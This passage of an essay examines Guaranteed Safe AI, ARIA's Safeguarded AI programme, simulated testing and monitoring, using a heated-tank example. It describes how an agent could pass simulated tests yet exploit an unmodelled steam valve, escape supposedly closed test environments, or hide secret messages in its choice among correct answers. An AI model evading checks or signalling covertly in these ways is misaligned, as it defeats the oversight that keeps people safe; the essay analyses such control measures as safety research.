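The two sides disagree most clearly about biology. Dickson thinks that nobody will prove that a DNA-synthesis machine is safe. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* offers a way to prove that a particular virus can't infect people:

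1. List every protein that the virus's genes code for.
2. List every protein on the surface of human cells.
3. Model each pair in a tiny patch of cell membrane, to see whether the viral protein could help the virus get in.
4. If no pair allows entry, the virus can't infect a human cell.

The test doesn't have to predict how ill a patient would become, so it needs much less than a simulation of a whole body. But it would also reject some useful gene therapies, which have to enter cells to work. The essay accepts this drawback and suggests that laboratories could later permit a suspicious sequence if they had an antibody that neutralises it.

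Zac Hatfield-Dodds thinks that proofs about biology are far beyond current science. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, he says they would require something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology, and points out that biologists don't yet know what much of the RNA in the human body does. The list of pairs avoids some of this difficulty, because a virus that can't enter a cell can't do anything inside it. But step 3 still requires a reliable model of how any two proteins interact. The test also covers only infection, and somebody could use a DNA sequence to make a poison.

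Human behaviour is harder to bound than the behaviour of proteins. Worden argues that a world model has to include the human social world, because AI can do as much unforeseen harm there as in the physical world. Dalrymple and colleagues don't expect anyone to build a model of human behaviour that is both accurate and easy to understand. They propose specifying a set of things each person might do and requiring the verifier to prove that the system is safe whichever of those things people do.

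This works well for the tank. The engineer can allow anyone in the building to open any hot tap at any time. If cold water replaces whatever they use, the tank will only get cooler, so her bound still holds. But it works badly for an agent that talks to people. If the caretaker might do anything after reading a message, he might open the steam valve, so the verifier can't approve any message, even "good morning". If the engineer assumes he will do only sensible things, she has to work out what a clever agent could convince him is sensible. One reader of *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* asked for a sketch of an over-approximation of human psychology, which would have to avoid both problems.

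The essay recommends the approach for areas that scientists understand well, such as electricity grids and supply chains, and accepts that it doesn't suit chatbots or problems that depend on what particular individuals do. It also limits the proposal to AI systems that can't discover and exploit new physical principles by computation alone, which excludes the most inventive agents anyone has imagined. The agent with the steam pipe is still within this limit, because it needed no new physics and only used a valve that the engineer had overlooked.

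### The programme in 2026

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has been trying to put these ideas into practice. ARIA's *TA2 Phase 1 programme solicitation call* (2025) describes Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme. The plan was to build a "gatekeeper", an AI system that would use a formal world model and safety specifications to control the risks from other AI agents. These agents would help manage physical systems, with a quantitative guarantee for each area of use.

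The programme changed course in November 2025 because, as ARIA (2025) explained, the most capable AI systems had improved faster than expected. Dalrymple, the programme's director, now thought it more useful to build better mathematical tools than to develop specialised AI systems to use them. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's work on applications has since moved its main focus from physical systems to cybersecurity.

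ARIA's *Safeguarded AI programme thesis v2* describes the new aim as an open-source toolkit that large numbers of AI agents could use to produce formally verified work quickly. ARIA still funds research on the theory, including ways to formally model more kinds of system. It is continuing the programme in its new form and opened another round of applications in September 2026.

Cybersecurity is a sensible choice, because people write the rules that software follows and can often state them completely. Hatfield-Dodds also broadly favours using AI to write verified software, though he doesn't think it can replace other work on AI safety. But the change postpones the attempt to give guarantees for AI that manages real physical systems, which would have done most to settle the argument with Dickson.

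### Simulated worlds

A world model can also be used to test an agent. The engineer could connect the agent to a simulated building and watch what it does for a simulated year before letting it control the real one. In *AI in a vat*, Rosas, Boyd and Baltieri (2025) study how much such a simulation has to contain. The title refers to a thought experiment in which a brain in a vat can't tell that it has no body, because a computer supplies the right signals.

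A complete simulation would be impossibly expensive, but most of it would also be unnecessary. A simple robot doesn't need a simulation of the whole planet down to its quantum physics. Rosas and colleagues argue that a simulation only has to reproduce the agent's interface, meaning how likely each sequence of outcomes is, given each sequence of actions:

p(y₀, y₁, …, yₜ | a₀, a₁, …, aₜ)

where each a is something the agent does and each y is what it then observes. Two simulations with the same interface are indistinguishable to the agent, however intelligent it is.

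Some world models with the right interface are far larger than others. One that always works records everything that has happened so far. Rosas and colleagues compare this to Borges's character Funes, who couldn't forget anything. With ten possible actions and ten possible outcomes, there are 100 combinations at each step, and so 10²⁰ possible histories after ten steps. A simulation of the tank can be much smaller. It can store just the temperature and the amount of water, and not when the heater was on, because two histories that leave the same amount of water at the same temperature will have the same future.

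Rosas and colleagues show how to compress some simulations further with quasi-probabilities, which behave like probabilities in the calculations but can be negative. The simulation then takes less memory, but its internal states are harder to interpret. An engineer who wants to know why a test ended badly might prefer another of their designs, which she can run backwards from the accident to its causes. Rosas and colleagues conclude that no single world model can be best in every respect, so engineers have to choose which purpose matters most.

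All of this assumes a fixed set of actions and outcomes. A simulated building may reproduce the heater's effects perfectly but leave out the steam valve. Because the agent can't open the valve in the simulation, it could pass every test and then damage the pipes by opening the valve in the real building. Wang and colleagues similarly warn that a simulated test's value depends on whether it covers the conditions in which the system will operate.

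The shielding condition for testing is that the agent can't affect anything outside the test. In 2026, AI developers found that they had wrongly assumed some test environments were closed.

### Extracting a model from the agent

Dalrymple and colleagues answer people who think the world is too complex to model by pointing to the most worrying AI systems, which could carry out complicated plans reliably. If a system can do that, they argue, it must be possible to make sufficiently accurate world models. But the system may have such a model when the engineers don't.

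In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) suggest a way to close this gap. They consider agents that can pursue many goals of up to n steps each, and that fail at most a fraction δ more often than the best possible agent. They prove that such an agent's choices contain enough information to reconstruct how its environment works. The method is to offer the agent choices between two goals. For example, if it must choose between making a valve open at least seven times in ten attempts and making it open fewer than seven times, its choice is evidence of how reliable the valve is.

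If P is the true probability that an action leads to a certain result, the reconstructed probability is wrong by at most

√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

For a perfect agent with goals of up to 51 steps, the largest possible error in the estimated probability of a result that happens half the time is 0.1. For a result that happens once in a thousand times, the error could be as large as 0.006, six times the probability itself. The reconstructed model can therefore be good for common events and almost useless for rare events, which may matter most for safety.

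In experiments with a randomly generated environment of 20 states and five actions, Richens and colleagues recovered fairly accurate models of it, even from agents that failed completely at some goals. They hope engineers can eventually use such models to supervise agents that understand their surroundings better than people do.

However, the proof assumes a fixed, finite set of states and that the agent can see which one it is in. The engineer also has to describe the goals she offers. She could discover what the agent has learned about the steam valve by asking it to choose between two goals that involve the valve, but she won't ask if she has never thought of the valve.

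### Allowing for conditions nobody has listed

The engineer still has several ways to protect the tank from sources of heat she doesn't know about. All of them cost something.

The simplest option is to loosen the bound. The tank can absorb an average of about 11.6 kW for three hours before it reaches 80°C. If the engineer wants to allow for up to 5 kW from unknown sources, she has to limit the heater to 6.6 kW. The water is then safe even if the agent finds the steam. But without steam, the heater can warm the water only to about 54°C in three hours, which is too cool if the clinic needs it at 60°C. If she allows for 12 kW from unknown sources, she can't switch the heater on at all.

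The original bound on the tank was a useful over-approximation, so one critic in the comments on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* went too far in calling the idea that such bounds are feasible "risible". But the criticism applies whenever the unknown part of the world could affect the outcome as much as the known part. For example, a model that allows for everything an inventive agent might do with an office building would probably rule out every action the agent could take.

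She could instead use a set of models and require the agent to be safe in all of them. One model might include the steam pipe, which would limit the heater to 6.6 kW, and another a half-empty tank, which would limit it to 5.8 kW. A third model with both problems would limit it to 0.8 kW. The lowest limit always applies, so adding a model can make the system safer but never more useful. Dalrymple and colleagues also allow the models to have probabilities. If the engineer thinks the models with steam are 2 per cent likely and the agent is safe in all the others, the risk is at most 2 per cent. Both methods still rely on a list of models, which may be incomplete.

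She could allow for that by reserving some probability for everything unlisted. If the chance that her model is wrong is one in 10,000 each night, the guarantee would hold for a year with a probability of at least 96 per cent. If the chance is one in 100, that minimum falls to less than 3 per cent. As with other catch-alls, she has no good way to estimate this chance.

An agent that looks for the best plan makes the number even less reliable. Wang and colleagues warn that optimisation can favour actions whose results the model predicts too optimistically. Suppose a planner uses the engineer's model to compare a thousand heating plans, and the model is wrong about one of them, which it describes as safe and the cheapest. A planner that chose at random would pick the faulty plan one time in a thousand, but one that looks for the cheapest safe plan would pick it every time. So the error rate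 measured on ordinary plans can be far lower than the error rate on the plans a good planner selects.

It may be safer to give the agent fewer powers. The engineer could disconnect the steam pipe and let the agent control only the heater switch. This protects her from many strategies she hasn't thought of, just as disconnecting a computer from its networks does. But she also loses the free heat. The agent is useful partly because it finds things she doesn't know about, and it will find fewer of them if it can act only in ways she has approved.

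*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* describes an extreme version of this, meant to stop an agent from hiding something harmful in an answer that looks correct. The verifier accepts an answer only with a proof that it is the only correct one. The agent can then only give that answer or decline, so it can't use a choice between correct answers to send a secret message or cause some other effect. But most practical problems have many good answers, so the essay also suggests limiting the agent's freedom to choose between them. If the agent can pick any of 1,024 approved heating schedules, for example, its choice can carry ten bits of information.

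The last possibility is to watch for signs that the model is wrong, and revise it. In ten minutes, the heater alone can warm the water by at most 2.9 degrees, while the heater and steam together can warm it by 4.3 degrees. A monitor that reads the thermometer every ten minutes would therefore detect the problem while the water was still at about 24°C, even if nobody had thought of steam. If the agent used the steam but turned the heater down to keep the total below 10 kW, the monitor would detect nothing, but the water would stay within the original bound.

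Monitoring is useful even to an engineer who has a guarantee, because she can be sure that her bound follows from her model and still want to know whether the model is true. The critic who called over-approximations risible thought monitoring was an excellent idea but pointless for anyone who believed they had a guarantee, overlooking the difference between a proof and its premises.

After an alarm, a backup system has to make the tank safe. Dalrymple and colleagues propose a similar arrangement for self-driving cars, in which a simpler backup system takes over when conditions no longer match the model. In one version, the verifier has to prove only that for the next two steps the backup could still recover, not that the main controller will always be safe. For the tank, the backup might switch off the heater and let in cold water. It has to work in conditions that the model didn't include,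 so switching off the heater alone would not be enough. The steam would keep warming the water.

Engineers can also make guarantees shorter and renew them more often. Even with the steam, the water can't get hotter than 72°C in two hours, because 15 kW supplies as much energy in two hours as 10 kW does in three. A two-hour guarantee would therefore have held despite the mistake. Dickson regards short guarantees as a serious limitation, and they are of little use for harms that develop over years. They work well for the tank because the engineer can check the temperature every two hours and renew the guarantee.

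Once the engineer has found the steam pipe, she can add it to her model. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* proposes to automate this step by having the agent build and update a symbolic model that a verifier can check. But if the data come only from the agent's own experience, the model may be slow to improve in areas the agent has had no reason to explore.

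Monitoring works for the tank because the temperature is in the model, it changes slowly, and an early mistake does no damage. The householder who hired the locksmith has none of these advantages. Her model doesn't record whether he has copied her key, so nothing looks wrong until somebody uses it. Chemists took more than forty years to understand the danger that chlorofluorocarbons posed to the ozone layer. In such cases the harm itself may be the first sign that the model is wrong, and the engineers have to rely on the limits they set on the agent's powers at the start.
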